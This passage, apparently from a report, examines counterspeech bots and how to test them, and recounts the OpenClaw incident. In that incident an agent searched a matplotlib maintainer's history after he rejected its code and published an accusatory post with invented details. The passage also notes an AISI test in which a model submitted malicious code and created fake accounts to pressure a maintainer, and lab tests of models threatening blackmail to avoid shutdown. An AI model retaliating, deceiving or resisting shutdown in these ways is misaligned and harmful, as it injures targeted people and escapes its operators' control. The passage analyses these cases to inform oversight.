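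According to the abstract, automated replies to insults can effectively reduce their rate, and appreciation worked best. But according to the headings in the body of the paper, the bots did not affect whether people insulted someone again, reduce the number of insults, or affect the rate at which people posted them. In the week after the intervention, users in the control group, who received no replies, posted an average of 1.14 insults. The averages for the seven reply strategies were all higher, ranging from 1.17 to 1.28, and their combined average was 1.22, about 7% above the control group.

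The abstract's claim rests on people who insult others often. Hemphill and colleagues fitted a model of the number of insults in the following week that took account of each user's behaviour in the previous month. If x is the percentage of a user's comments in that month that were insults, the model predicts that a reply multiplies next week's insults by

1.064 × 0.987ˣ.

The first number is the effect on someone with no previous insults, an increase of 6.4%. Each additional percentage point of previous insults then reduces the multiplier by 1.3%. It reaches 1, where the reply makes no difference, at

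x = ln(1.064) / −ln(0.987) ≈ 4.7.

A reply therefore predicts more insults from users whose comments are insults less than about 4.7% of the time, and fewer from users above that rate. The model predicts a fall of about 7% for a user whose comments were insults 10% of the time, and about 18% for a user at 20%. If the model is right, a bot that answered every insult it found would reduce insults from habitual offenders but increase them from people who had lost their temper once.

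The benefit for habitual offenders is uncertain. A separate model predicts that insults will make up a larger percentage of these users' comments after a reply. For a user with a previous rate of 10%, it predicts 2.9% in the following week without a reply and 3.2% with one. Hemphill and colleagues suggest that frequent insulters may have become less active after a reply without becoming less antisocial. They found no overall difference in the number of comments between the treated and control groups, but frequent insulters could still have posted less. In either case, the results support the abstract's claim about the *rate* of insults less than they would support a claim about the number.

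The strategies differed more than the overall average suggests. The table applies the count model to two users, one 1% of whose comments in the previous month were insults and one for whom the figure was 10%. It leaves out apologising and avoidance, which had no significant effect in the model.

| Strategy | Example | Previous rate 1% | Previous rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appreciate | "I love this sub when we stay friendly." | 25% more insults | 22% fewer |
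| Confront | "Why so many insults?" | 6% more | 22% fewer |
| Compromise | "I get what you're saying. Let's try to stay calm though." | 12% fewer | 8% fewer |
| Meme | An image or GIF about staying calm | 1% more | 21% more |
| Smooth | "Whoo, this got intense! Everyone alright?" | 33% more | 33% more |

Appreciation, the study's recommended strategy, is among the worst choices for someone who rarely insults people. It is predicted to help only people whose previous rate was above about 5.3%. Compromise looks best at every rate in this table, yet Hemphill and colleagues advise moderators against it because it did badly in the model of percentages. Neither ranking is reliable, because the table has only 269 to 509 people per strategy. The researchers also say they did not set out to test individual strategies formally. An operator who relied on the abstract alone could easily choose the wrong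 strategy for most members of a fairly polite group.

Nobody in either experiment received a neutral reply, such as a remark about the weather. Without that comparison, it is hard to separate the effect of a reply's content from the effect of any stranger joining an argument. Hemphill and colleagues acknowledge this problem and rely partly on differences between their strategies to show that the wording mattered.

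### Rebuking people who insulted no one

A bot can also start a quarrel by replying to someone who did nothing wrong. Hemphill and colleagues tested their insult classifier on 547 comments, 272 of them insults. It caught 60% of the insults (its recall) and wrongly flagged 8% of the other comments. As a result, 88% of the comments it flagged were insults. This figure, the classifier's precision, determines how often a bot's rebukes go to the right person.

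About half the comments in the test were insults, but ordinary threads contain far fewer. If b is the share of comments that are insults, the precision is

0.60b / (0.60b + 0.08(1 − b)).

If 5% of 10,000 comments were insults, the classifier would correctly flag 300 of the 500 insults and wrongly flag 760 of the 9,500 harmless comments. Only about 28% of its flags would be right. If 1% of comments were insults, that figure would fall to about 7%. The drop comes from the larger share of harmless comments, since the classifier's error rates are the same as on the test.

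The researchers expected false positives, so they also required a comment to contain "you" or a similar pronoun as a likely subject, grammatically connected to a word from a list of insults. "You are pathetic" would pass, but "What a pathetic decision by the council" would not. The published accuracy figures describe the classifier without this rule, so the bots' precision on live comments was probably well above 28%. To bring precision back to 88% in the example without losing any real insults, the rule would have to remove about 95% of the false positives. Some would be hard to catch, such as an advertisement for Mr Haddad's café that reads "You'd be an idiot to skip the croissants", because it contains both the pronoun and the insult.

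False positives could help explain why replies seemed to backfire with people who rarely insulted anyone. These people are more likely to have entered the experiment because a comment was wrongly flagged. One of the bot's messages was "Just stop with the insults already", which is irritating to someone who hasn't insulted anybody. Among people who insulted others more often, more of the rebukes would be deserved. Reading a sample of the flagged comments by hand would test this and show whether some groups were wrongly flagged more often than others, as happens with other classifiers.

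The control group contained the same kinds of mistake, so the comparison between groups is still fair. It measures the effect of replying to everyone the software flagged, which is the effect an operator would get by copying the system. The effect on people who had really insulted someone could be better. Bär and colleagues had a person read each post before anyone replied, so outright false positives are less likely to explain their results.

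### Resentment at being corrected by the wrong person

People often dislike being corrected by a stranger, and some respond by doing more of whatever the stranger objected to. Psychologists call this reactance, but it does not fully explain how people respond to corrections. *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted* (Munger, 2016) kept the message the same, changed the apparent sender, and found that the effect of the correction differed.

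In 2015 Munger found 242 white men on Twitter who had directed an anti-black slur at another user. Some received a reply reminding them that such language hurts real people, and a control group received no reply. The replies came from accounts whose cartoon avatars differed only in skin colour, with names chosen to match. Some accounts had at most ten followers and others had at least 500.

Only the white accounts with many followers significantly reduced the men's use of the slur. Men who received replies from these accounts used it 0.26 fewer times a day than the control group in the first week and 0.11 fewer times a day over a month. The effect was no longer significant after two months. Among the 84 men who showed their real name or face, a reply from a black account with few followers increased use of the slur by 0.28 times a day in the first week. Each of the five conditions had only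 about 17 of these men, so a larger study may not find the same increase.

Some of the men resented the correction. About 30% answered the bot, and one sent it two abusive tweets. The reduction was statistically clearer after two weeks than after one, which Munger attributes to a short burst of reactance. Yet men answered at about the same rate whichever account had replied to them, so a rude answer was a poor predictor of how someone would behave over the following month. An operator who judges a bot by the angry replies it gets could switch off one that works.

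Munger later studied partisan insults and named shared social identity as the main way people accept a new norm. If that is right, a reply bot is at a disadvantage because an openly automated account belongs to no one's group. A new bot also has as little standing as Munger's accounts with few followers. Munger's "bots" were not automated, since Munger sent every tweet by hand. A respected member of the town's group might get a better response than a bot posting the same sentence.

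### Recognising a machine

Bär and colleagues suspect that readers of the tailored replies realised a language model had written them and felt deceived. They cite research in which people reacted badly to empathy from a model once they knew its source, and other work suggesting that tailored messages are easier to recognise as written by a model. But they did not ask participants who or what they thought had written the replies. The Reddit results also suggest this is not the whole explanation, because the bots there posted human-written messages, which still failed to help most people. In Munger's study, only three of the 242 men accused the account of being a bot.

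People may be less hostile to a bot, or to the person who calls on it, because it is a machine. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that users wrote themselves with 50 in which users brought in Grok. The false claims concerned elections, vaccines, immigration, climate change and mass shootings. Within 24 hours, 72% of the human corrections and none of those involving Grok had drawn a personal attack on the person who made them.

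This large difference has several possible causes besides Grok's effect on people's tempers. The Grok group included users who had simply asked Grok whether a claim was true, and asking provokes people less than telling them they are wrong. The sample also contained only corrections that had received at least one reply. When a user tags Grok, that reply may be Grok's own answer, so some of the 50 may have had no human response. Insults aimed at Grok or at anyone else in the thread did not count. Users who bring in Grok may also be less combative. Grok could still account for some of the difference, but a randomised experiment would probably find a much smaller effect.

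The bystanders in the study by Wang and colleagues knew that the replies they read to hateful posts came from a bot. It was named Civilbot and carried a "platform" tag, and GPT-5 generated its replies. Several of the 52 participants thought that people wouldn't bother arguing with a robot. They objected when it claimed to have feelings or loyalties. One responded to the idea that the bot "stands with" a group by saying it was "just typing words". Replies that offered facts and reasoning scored significantly better than emotional ones on both quality and acceptance.

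Wang and colleagues studied young Chinese volunteers on a simulated site, not people who post hate. Still, their findings fit one of the results from X, where the model's appeals to empathy coincided with the largest rise in toxicity. A bot that expresses sympathy, unlike one that only corrects a fact, makes a claim about itself that readers have good reason to doubt, much as Meta AI did when it claimed to have a child.

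A reply that passes as human isn't necessarily persuasive. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, crowdworkers rated four kinds of model-written reply as less artificial than the study's standard version, but also as less relevant, less truthful and less likely to persuade. Bär and colleagues used only accounts that looked human, so their study can't separate a dislike of machines from a dislike of being tricked. An experiment that sent identical replies from unlabelled accounts and accounts labelled as automated could show how much it matters that people know a reply is automated.

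### Correcting someone in front of an audience

A public rebuke also embarrasses people. If the person who posted about Mr Haddad deletes the post after a bot objects, everyone who saw the exchange may take the deletion as an admission. Leaving the post up or defending it avoids that embarrassment. This could partly explain why appeals to empathy reduced deletions on X. It can't be the full explanation, because generic warnings were just as public, and the people who received them deleted their posts about as often as the control group did.

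Munger's results give weak support to the idea that embarrassment matters. The men who reacted badly to the black account with few followers were those who showed their name or face, and so had more to lose in public. But Munger warns that men who had chosen to be anonymous may have differed in other ways. None of these experiments sent the same message both publicly and privately, which would be the obvious way to measure the effect of an audience. A private message might calm more posters, but Mr Haddad's daughter, who has read the post, would still see nobody object to it.

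For readers like her, a reply could be worth posting even if it has no effect on the person who wrote the hostile post. Some of Wang and colleagues' participants said that Civilbot's replies calmed them down or reassured them that others opposed hate. Some felt encouraged to speak up themselves. Others were happy to leave replying to the bot, or lost confidence after reading its weak arguments. On average, the bot only slightly increased participants' confidence in answering hate and their willingness to do so.

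Replies that readers like may not restrain the person they answer. On Reddit, the bots' memes and their remarks about leaving an ugly conversation earned the most karma, the site's measure of upvotes against downvotes. But in the count model, memes were the only strategy that did worse as people's previous rate of insults rose. An operator who tracked only upvotes would miss this and conclude that memes were a success. Readers may have enjoyed the memes because the joke was at someone's expense.

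Both field experiments tracked only the person who received the reply. A dispute can also escalate when other people join in, as when three strangers take up the argument about Mr Haddad's inspection. A bot's reply might calm the post's author but start an argument among other readers, which neither experiment would have recorded.

### Replies that don't fit the post

Automated replies can misjudge the posts they answer. One of Civilbot's readers felt that a rebuke to a mild opinion was "like attacking someone", and another saw Civilbot misunderstand a post and argue against a claim the poster hadn't made. Participants also found a friendly tone absurd in reply to extreme hate. On Reddit, the software picked its messages at random, so a vicious insult could get the reply "Hey man, do you need a hug?"

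A reply can match a post's subject and still fit it poorly because it is out of proportion. On X, the replies that the model wrote for the particular post did worse than the fixed ones. One user called the investor Bill Ackman a parasite whose opinion was meaningless, and the model's reply warned of damage to the user's professional reputation and "potential legal repercussions". Such consequences are far-fetched for an insult to a public figure, and mentioning them invites an argument about the law. A fixed warning contains fewer claims for an angry person to dispute. Bär and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would explain why more specific warnings were less effective.

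The model on X was given only the hateful post, not the conversation around it or anything else the poster had written. *Contextualized Counterspeech* used the same setup as its standard version and called it "generic". The two studies therefore don't contradict each other as directly as their titles suggest. The study on X found that a model given only the post did worse than fixed messages, while *Contextualized Counterspeech* found that a model given more information sometimes did better than the generic version.

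*Contextualized Counterspeech* used Llama 2 13B, an older model, to answer 128 toxic comments from political communities on Reddit. Nearly 4,800 crowdworkers rated replies from seven versions of the system. One version's prompt included up to two preceding messages, and another's also included ten of the commenter's earlier posts. Both matched or beat the standard version. Raters who saw only the comment and the reply thought the version with both kinds of context was more likely than the standard one to persuade the commenter. Among raters who also saw the context, only the version with the preceding messages alone was rated significantly more likely to do so.

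The other four versions, which the researchers had fine-tuned on collections of counterspeech, Reddit conversations or both, did worse. One of them received the same context as the best version, yet 91% of its replies showed no sign of asking anyone to behave differently, and 9% were toxic. The researchers traced the missing requests mainly to one collection of counterspeech, whose examples rebut a hateful message without addressing its author. They traced the toxic replies to the Reddit conversations, about 19% of which exceeded the study's toxicity threshold. The standard model and the two successful versions produced no replies above that threshold, so an operator who wants a bot to sound local has a strong reason to add context to the prompt rather than fine-tune the model.

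The raters guessed how someone else would react, while Bär and colleagues measured what people on X did after they had posted something hateful. An angry poster may respond very differently from a paid rater with no stake in the quarrel. Tailoring remains a promising hypothesis until someone tests the better-informed replies on real users. The fixed warning is the only approach in these two studies with a measured benefit over silence, though the evidence for that benefit is shaky.

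Raters did agree that replies expressing mainly anger were significantly less persuasive than others. Replies that conveyed trust or anticipation had the highest median scores. Cheerful replies also rated poorly, particularly at steering the wider conversation. Civilbot's readers similarly wanted a friendly but serious tone, with some reasoning.

### When a bot should stay silent

These explanations lead to different remedies. A better trigger would fix the problem if false positives cause most of it, but neither a better trigger nor better wording would help much if people object to the messenger. The evidence for the messenger is the most direct because, of these experiments, only Munger's varied a suspected cause while keeping the message the same. But that study was small, and the platform has changed a great deal since. Evidence for poor fit is plentiful but mostly opinion. The evidence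 for public shaming or recognition of a machine consists of patterns that other causes could also produce.

An operator can run a fair trial without knowing which explanation is right. The software can leave a random half of the flagged posts unanswered, and the operator can then compare how the threads continue and what the same people post later. The operator should compare people with and without a history of insults separately, since an average over both could hide harm to the larger group. In a small town's group, a trial might take years to produce a clear answer, so silence is the safer default for a first offence, and a person should confirm that a post is hostile before a bot objects to it.

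Software can also help without posting replies itself. *The role of AI in counterspeech*, a study from the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt), describes systems that help people find hateful posts, decide whether to answer, and word the answer. The study suggests these systems may be most useful to people who feel unsure of themselves or have little experience of counterspeech. A neighbour who wants to defend Mr Haddad but doesn't know how to begin could get a draft, correct any mistakes about the town, and post it under a name the other members recognise.

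## Agents that carry on a dispute

A bot that answers an insult with one message can make a person angrier, but its involvement usually ends there. An agent can also look up the person and publish something about them elsewhere. In February 2026, after Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib volunteer, rejected an agent's code, the agent looked him up and published an attack on him.

It ran on OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer, where they can work unattended for days.

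### What memory, research and publishing add

A language model by itself keeps nothing from one session to the next. OpenClaw saves notes in text files and gives them to the model in later sessions. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks considers this lasting memory a risk in addition to the software's access to private data, its exposure to strangers' text and its ability to send messages. Text that someone plants in the notes, or a record of an old argument, could change what the agent does days later.

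Suppose a moderator of the town's group deletes a bot's false claim about Mr Haddad's inspection. A summoned reply bot does nothing more until someone tags it again. An agent could respond to the deletion by searching for the moderator's name, finding an old post praising Mr Haddad's croissants, and publishing a page that accuses the moderator of favouritism. The moderator can delete comments in the group but not a page on another site. People who later look up the moderator, and bots that use retrieval, may find the accusation without the thread that explains it.

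### From a closed request to a public accusation

People download matplotlib about 130 million times a month. Its maintainers, the volunteers who decide which changes to accept, had been receiving many poor contributions written with AI, so they had begun requiring that a person who understands the change take responsibility for any new code.

On 10 February an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to the library. According to Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident* (2026), the change swapped one function for another in three files and, in the agent's own benchmark, cut the time for an operation by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. The task was labelled "Good first issue", which the project uses for work that new human contributors can learn on. Shambaugh closed the request. In his note he wrote that the account's website described it as an OpenClaw agent and that "this issue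 is intended for human contributors", but he did not criticise the code.

Shambaugh describes the closure as routine in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent responded on 11 February with a blog post of about 1,100 words that named him in the title. The post attributed the closure to insecurity and a wish to protect a "little fiefdom". The agent had gone through Shambaugh's contributions, found that he had submitted speed improvements himself, and presented this as hypocrisy. It had also searched the wider internet for information about him, and the post stated invented details as fact. Willison (2026) quotes the comment the agent left in the matplotlib thread with a link to the post: "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

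In a second post, the agent listed lessons from the episode, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". After people in the thread objected, it apologised there and in a third post, conceding that its response had been "inappropriate and personal". By then an apology had become a likely thing to write, as with Meta AI's apology to the New York parents. The agent still left the accusation up and went on submitting code to other projects.

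Shambaugh compares the episode to laboratory tests in which models tried to avoid being shut down by threatening to reveal an affair. The agent made no threat before it published its post, so its conduct was closer to retaliation than to blackmail. But a maintainer who knew that rejecting a request might lead to such a post could feel pressure to accept the next one.

Readers' reactions depended a good deal on where they came across the story. In the matplotlib thread, the agent's comment drew 245 thumbs-down and seven thumbs-up. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that roughly a quarter of commenters across the wider controversy sided with the agent. People in the thread could see the reason for the closure a few lines up, while those who followed a link to the agent's blog saw only the accusation.

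Shambaugh was also unusually well placed to answer. He already knew the author was software, so he did not have to fear a stalker. He had removed his personal details from data brokers' lists, and he could spend hours that day writing his own account. He worries more about people without those advantages, and about an employer's chatbot finding the accusation when it reviews a job application.

About six days after the attack, the person who ran the agent came forward anonymously and called it a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator apologized conditionally, writing, "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The operator did not explain why the agent had kept running for those six days. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down and asked GitHub to preserve the account as a record. The account then became inactive.

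### An ordinary personality file

OpenClaw reads an agent's character from a file called SOUL.md, which forms part of the system prompt. MJ Rathbun's operator published the agent's file, and Shambaugh reproduces it. The file contains none of the elaborate tricks used to get around a model's safety training. Apart from the opening, which describes the agent as a "scientific programming God", most of it reads like a request for a blunt and capable assistant. The table lists some of its lines, each with an innocent use and a use that fits the attack.

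| Line in the file | Use in coding | Use after the closure |
|---|---|---|
| "Have strong opinions." | Recommend one fix instead of listing five | State a guess about Shambaugh's motives as fact |
| "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." | Defend a correct fix against a mistaken objection | Treat a routine closure as bullying |
| "Be resourceful." | Read the documentation before asking for help | Search a reviewer's history for ammunition |
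| "Call things out." | Warn the owner about a bad plan | Accuse a reviewer in public |
| "Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." | Keep passwords out of the code | Use anything about a person that is already public |

Most of these lines make sense between an assistant and its owner, who has asked for frankness and can tell it to stop, but nothing in the file limits them to the owner. The agent worked among strangers, and the file has no rule about naming people or about what to do when a project rejects its work. It does say "Don't be an asshole", but a model that treats the closure as discrimination can write an attack that reads like a defence of fairness.

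The operator had also told the agent to keep a public blog, write there often about its work, and "document engagement on GitHub". The operator wanted to read the blog instead of getting messages, so the agent publicly posted progress reports that would normally be private. After a rejection, the next report would naturally be about the person who had rejected the code. The web also has plenty of furious posts by people whose contributions a project has turned down, and a model with a combative character and a blog to fill could easily write in the same style.

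The operator's day-to-day messages were only a few words long, such as "any blog updates?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on one of its requests, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent reported the angry reaction to the matplotlib post, the operator wrote, "you should act more professional". An employee might take that as a reprimand and delete the post, but the agent received only a vague sentence about tone that didn't mention the post.

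The file still can't be the whole explanation, because the attack broke several of its rules. Those rules include brevity and "Charm over cruelty", but the agent wrote a 1,100-word attack. It is easy to pick out the lines that fit once the result is known, and nobody has published a test of the same agent with and without them. Such a test would be hard to run because the operator switched between models from several companies.

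It is also unclear who wrote the most important lines. OpenClaw's standard file includes an invitation for the agent to revise it, and this one ends with an instruction to update it "as you learn who you are". The operator says they don't know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added, and that the agent spent time early on at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Chirper's agents drifted from their backstories, so drift is plausible here too. But mistakes like "Your a scientific programming God!" and "1st ammendment" look like a person's typing. Shambaugh noticed that the operator's statement has curly apostrophes where the agent's posts have straight ones, and took this as a sign that the operator had written the statement in a word processor. In the copy of the file on his site, the "Don't stand down" line has curly apostrophes and the other lines have straight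 ones. This is weak evidence that somebody pasted the line in, though the agent could have copied it from a web page.

### How much the agent did by itself

Many readers doubted from the start that software had done this unprompted. Willison thought it looked like something an OpenClaw bot might do, but noted that an owner can also prompt a bot to behave this way while staying in full control. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* argued that the information then online could not show whether MJ Rathbun was an agent at all.

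Shambaugh later estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without instruction or approval. The remaining 25% was the chance that a person was behind the attack, either because the operator ordered or approved the post (20%) or because a human was pretending to be an AI (5%).

The best forensic evidence is the account's activity on GitHub, which Shambaugh compiled using a method from a reader, Robert Lehmann. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The accusation appeared eight hours into this period, and the apology appeared later in it. The agent also produced posts of about 1,000 words one after another, with research and factual errors, faster than a person could have written them by hand.

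All of this counts against a human impostor, because a person would have had to sleep. It helps very little in deciding whether the operator gave an order, since one message reading "write a post about this guy" would have left the same trace on GitHub. As a made-up example, give each of the three explanations a one-third chance at the start, and suppose that this pattern of activity is 90% likely if an agent was running, with or without an order, and 10% likely if a person was pretending to be one. The probability of an impostor then falls to 0.1/(0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1), or about 5%, while the other two explanations stay equal at about 47% each.

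Shambaugh therefore needs other grounds for preferring the first explanation to the second. He points out that a troll would probably not have had the agent apologise, or have stopped at one target, and that nobody had much reason to expect the story to spread. These are fair points, but they concern motive. The most direct evidence is the operator's denial, which comes from an anonymous person with an interest in playing down their role. It is also garbled. One clause reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", although the denials on either side suggest that the operator left out a "not". No log of the operator's messages is public. The agent's remark that guidance came only after the incident adds almost nothing, because the same comment appears to name the agent as its own operator.

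There is fairly strong evidence that a model wrote the accusation, but much weaker evidence that nobody asked for it. Responsibility for what came next is easier to determine, because the operator, by their own account, knew that people were objecting to the post, and the agent kept running.

### Invented quotations in the news

On 13 February the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the case. It included quotations attributed to Shambaugh's blog, but he had never written them. In one, he supposedly warned that inaccurate content "can become part of a persistent public record". In his second post, which Longterm Wiki preserves, Shambaugh suggests a likely cause. His site blocks AI tools, so a reporter's tool may have failed to open the page and made up plausible quotations instead.

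Two days later, Ars Technica admitted in its *Editor's Note* (2026) that an AI tool had generated the quotations, called this "a serious failure of our standards" and retracted the article. According to the OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026), the site dismissed the senior AI reporter who had co-written the article, and the tools involved were ChatGPT and an experimental tool based on Claude Code.

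The false quotations were milder than the agent's attack, and they roughly matched Shambaugh's views. But readers had more reason to believe them, because they came from a news site that seemed to be on his side. They were also much easier to correct, because Shambaugh knew whom to ask and the site had a reputation to protect. He could not find out who ran the agent until that person chose to write to him.

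### Where a pause would have broken the sequence

The agent could act at every stage without waiting for anyone. A requirement that a person approve the next step could have changed the outcome at several points:

1. **Before the code went in.** A person who read the discussion of the task would have learned that the project was keeping it for human newcomers.
2. **After the closure.** The agent was already in the habit of reporting comments to the operator. "You respond, dont ask me" turned an existing pause into a notification.
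3. **Before the accusation went online.** If the software had held any post that named a person, the draft would have stayed private, whatever had led the model to write it.
4. **Before a change to the personality file.** The file told the agent to inform its user of changes, but not to wait for consent. If the agent added "Don't stand down" itself, this is where someone could have refused the line.
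5. **After the first complaints.** Halting the agent here would have come too late to prevent the attack, but the operator could have removed the post and spared other projects several days of requests.

The third measure is the most useful because it doesn't require anyone to foresee how a file or a closure will affect the model. It would also have caused little inconvenience, since few progress reports on code need to discuss a named person's character. However, the agent used the same GitHub command-line tool for its blog, comments and code, so the operator would have needed a separate rule for publishing.

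Approval works only if the person giving it reads the draft, and an operator who writes "respond how you want" might approve anything. If the possibility that Shambaugh put at 20% is true, asking the operator would not have stopped the post, and only someone else could have.

The October *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) describes a July 2026 test in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. AISI writes that the maintainer caught the code and refused it, and that no real-world harm resulted. It cautions that it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards for the test.

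## Testing a reply system before it may post

AISI's test reached a real maintainer because the model had internet access. The operator of a reply bot can do most of the testing without posting anything, then finish with a small trial in the real community. More realistic tests are slower and more expensive.

### Fixed test sets

A fixed test set is a collection of stored posts, each with the thread, pictures and search results the bot would have had. The bot drafts a reply to every post, and a person or a program compares the draft with a known answer. For the café thread, the answer is the county's inspection record, and a draft fails if it gives a date that isn't in the record. HalluHard and the paired-prompt tests for unequal treatment work this way.

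The operator can repeat the test with the same posts after every edit to the system prompt and see which replies got worse. The set should include some posts that call for no reply, such as a joke or a member's thanks to a neighbour, so that the test can catch a bot that answers everything.

A fixed test set can't show what happens after a reply, because the people in a stored thread can't respond to it. It also works poorly when there is no single right answer. For example, there are many decent ways to ask people to stop insulting Mr Haddad, and a program that compared drafts with one stored example would mark most of them wrong.

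### Model judges

A model judge is a language model that grades another model's output. It uses the post and a written standard to score a reply or pick the better of two. It can grade thousands of replies overnight and spares people from reading abuse all day, but its grades are only useful if they match the grades people would give.

Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, compared 12 open models with human experts. The models graded 1,400 human-written replies to hateful messages for relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and suitability. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

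κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The best model reached 0.19 when scoring single replies and 0.25 when choosing between two replies to the same message.

A kappa of 0.25 may mean that the judge agreed with the experts only slightly more often than if it had always answered "tie". The experts scored the first reply as more coherent in 115 pairs, the second in 111, and the two as equal in the other 224, so always answering "tie" would have matched them on 50% of pairs. If the judge used each of the three labels as often as the experts' scores did, chance agreement would be 37%, and a kappa of 0.25 would mean agreement on 53% of pairs. The best model reached a higher kappa, 0.35, when it scored each reply separately and the researchers compared the scores.

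The models agreed with one another much more than with the experts. The closest pair reached a kappa of 0.76, but neither model got above 0.21 with the experts on the same task. A second model added to check the first may therefore repeat its mistakes instead of catching them.

The judges in this test were well behind today's best models. Their task was also hard, because the experts rated 95% of the replies 1 or 2 out of 5 for coherence, and it is harder to tell a bad reply from a slightly less bad one than to spot an outrageous one. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, tested six judges on 11 kinds of bias and found that they generally scored biased answers lower than unbiased versions of the same answers. A judge is probably good enough to reject the worst drafts, but I would not trust it to choose between two decent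 versions of a bot.

Judges also have known weaknesses that an operator can reduce. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running every comparison twice with the order of the replies swapped. If the preference changes, the operator records a tie or asks a person to decide. Judges tend to favour long answers, so their instructions should penalise unnecessary length. Giving the judge a reference answer also helps, because without the inspection record it can only assess whether a reply about Mr Haddad sounds plausible.

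Scores can also bunch together. *From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models as mediators in 737 hostile Reddit threads. Each model had two tasks: judging which claims were unfair and what had provoked people, and steering the conversation by writing a message to calm them down. Three large models proposed criteria for each thread, a fourth merged them, and three people checked the result. A small model, Llama 3 8B, then graded the outputs from 1 to 10.

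The 12 averages ranged only from 7.81 to 8.41. Commercial models scored higher than open ones on average, and Li and colleagues conclude that they are clearly better, but GPT-5 and the small open model Qwen3-4B both scored 8.21. Either a small model can mediate about as well as GPT-5, or the judge didn't detect the difference.

The study's split between judging and steering is still worth copying. In the café thread, good judging would mean noticing that nobody has produced a record of a failed inspection, and good steering would mean asking politely whether anyone has one. A bot that steers well but judges badly might calm everyone down while treating the rumour as fact. On average across the study's six topics, Claude 3.5 Haiku did best at judging and Claude 4.5 Haiku at steering, though the gaps are too small to mean much.

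### Simulated users

An operator can test how a community might respond to a bot's reply by having language models play its members. The software gives each simulated user a personality and the thread so far, inserts the bot's reply, and scores what the users write next. In *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems*, Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos (2025) estimate that a discussion costs about half a cent with small models, compared with $9.31 with people.

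*Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti, 2025) describes a simulator that runs every conversation twice with the same 30 users, topics and random seed. In one run, a user whose post scores above 0.6 for toxicity gets a message from a moderator and remembers it. Any difference between the runs must then come from the moderation, a cleaner comparison than any real community allows.

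The simulated users at first produced too few toxic posts for this to work. The researchers had chosen an "uncensored" model, but when the prompt didn't mention toxic language, only 0.03% of posts crossed the threshold. With 30 users acting 50 times each, a run has about 1,500 posts, so that rate would trigger roughly one intervention every two runs. Most conversations would have been identical in both versions, so the test could hardly have distinguished good moderators from bad ones.

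| Instruction to simulated users | Posts that trigger moderation | Interventions per 1,500 posts |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of toxic language | 0.03% | 0.5 |
| Toxic language allowed | 27.43% | 411 |
| Decide from personality and context | 8.12% | 122 |

Fidone and colleagues chose the third instruction because it produced a spread of toxicity close to that of real Reddit comments. But simulated users can be rude as often as real ones and still respond unrealistically to a moderator. Over five runs, neutral messages tailored to each user cut total toxicity by about 8% on average, compared with about 2% for a fixed message. On X, however, fixed warnings did better than tailored ones.

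The simulator's prompts may explain part of this conflict. After a moderator's message, they included an instruction for the simulated user to decide on toxic language "based on your personality, past moderation and the topic of the post". Real people get no instruction to take a moderator into account. The tailored messages also used a full personality profile, which a bot on X would not have. Fidone and colleagues acknowledge that simulated responses to moderation still need to be compared with those of real people.

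Li and colleagues also simulated users, and report that mediation reduced toxicity. Their results table covers threads with mediation but not the same threads without it, so it doesn't show how large the reduction was.

In many simulations, the simulated users are too polite. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on customer-service tasks from a popular benchmark that normally uses simulated users. The simulated customers were more cooperative, and when the assistant made a mistake they quietly tried something else instead of complaining, so the assistant succeeded more often with them than with people. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. In a similar comparison, *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found polite expressions such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of simulated users' turns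 and 19.9% of real users'. Telling the simulated users to be less polite helped only partly.

Neighbours in a quarrel are probably harder to imitate than customers with a booking to change. Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos found that simulated members ignored trolls until the prompt told them to respond to toxic comments. Without such a prompt, an operator's simulation of Mr Haddad's daughter might thank the bot for its concern instead of writing "Delete this lie".

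Simulations are more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. The same researchers used models as facilitators, to take part in discussions and keep them constructive. They told the models to step in only when necessary, but the models stepped in at nearly every opportunity. A bot that intervenes too often among polite simulated users will probably do the same among real ones, and an operator can find this out in a simulation for a few dollars.

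### People who play the user

In an early study of language models as moderators, *Can Language Model Moderators Improve the Health of Online Discourse?*, Cho, Liu and colleagues (2023) took 20 heated Reddit conversations and had 28 crowdworkers continue them with a moderator bot, playing the author of the controversial comment. The bot and the crowdworker took three turns each. The crowdworker then rated the bot from 0 to 4 on whether it was specific and fair, and on whether it had made them more cooperative and respectful.

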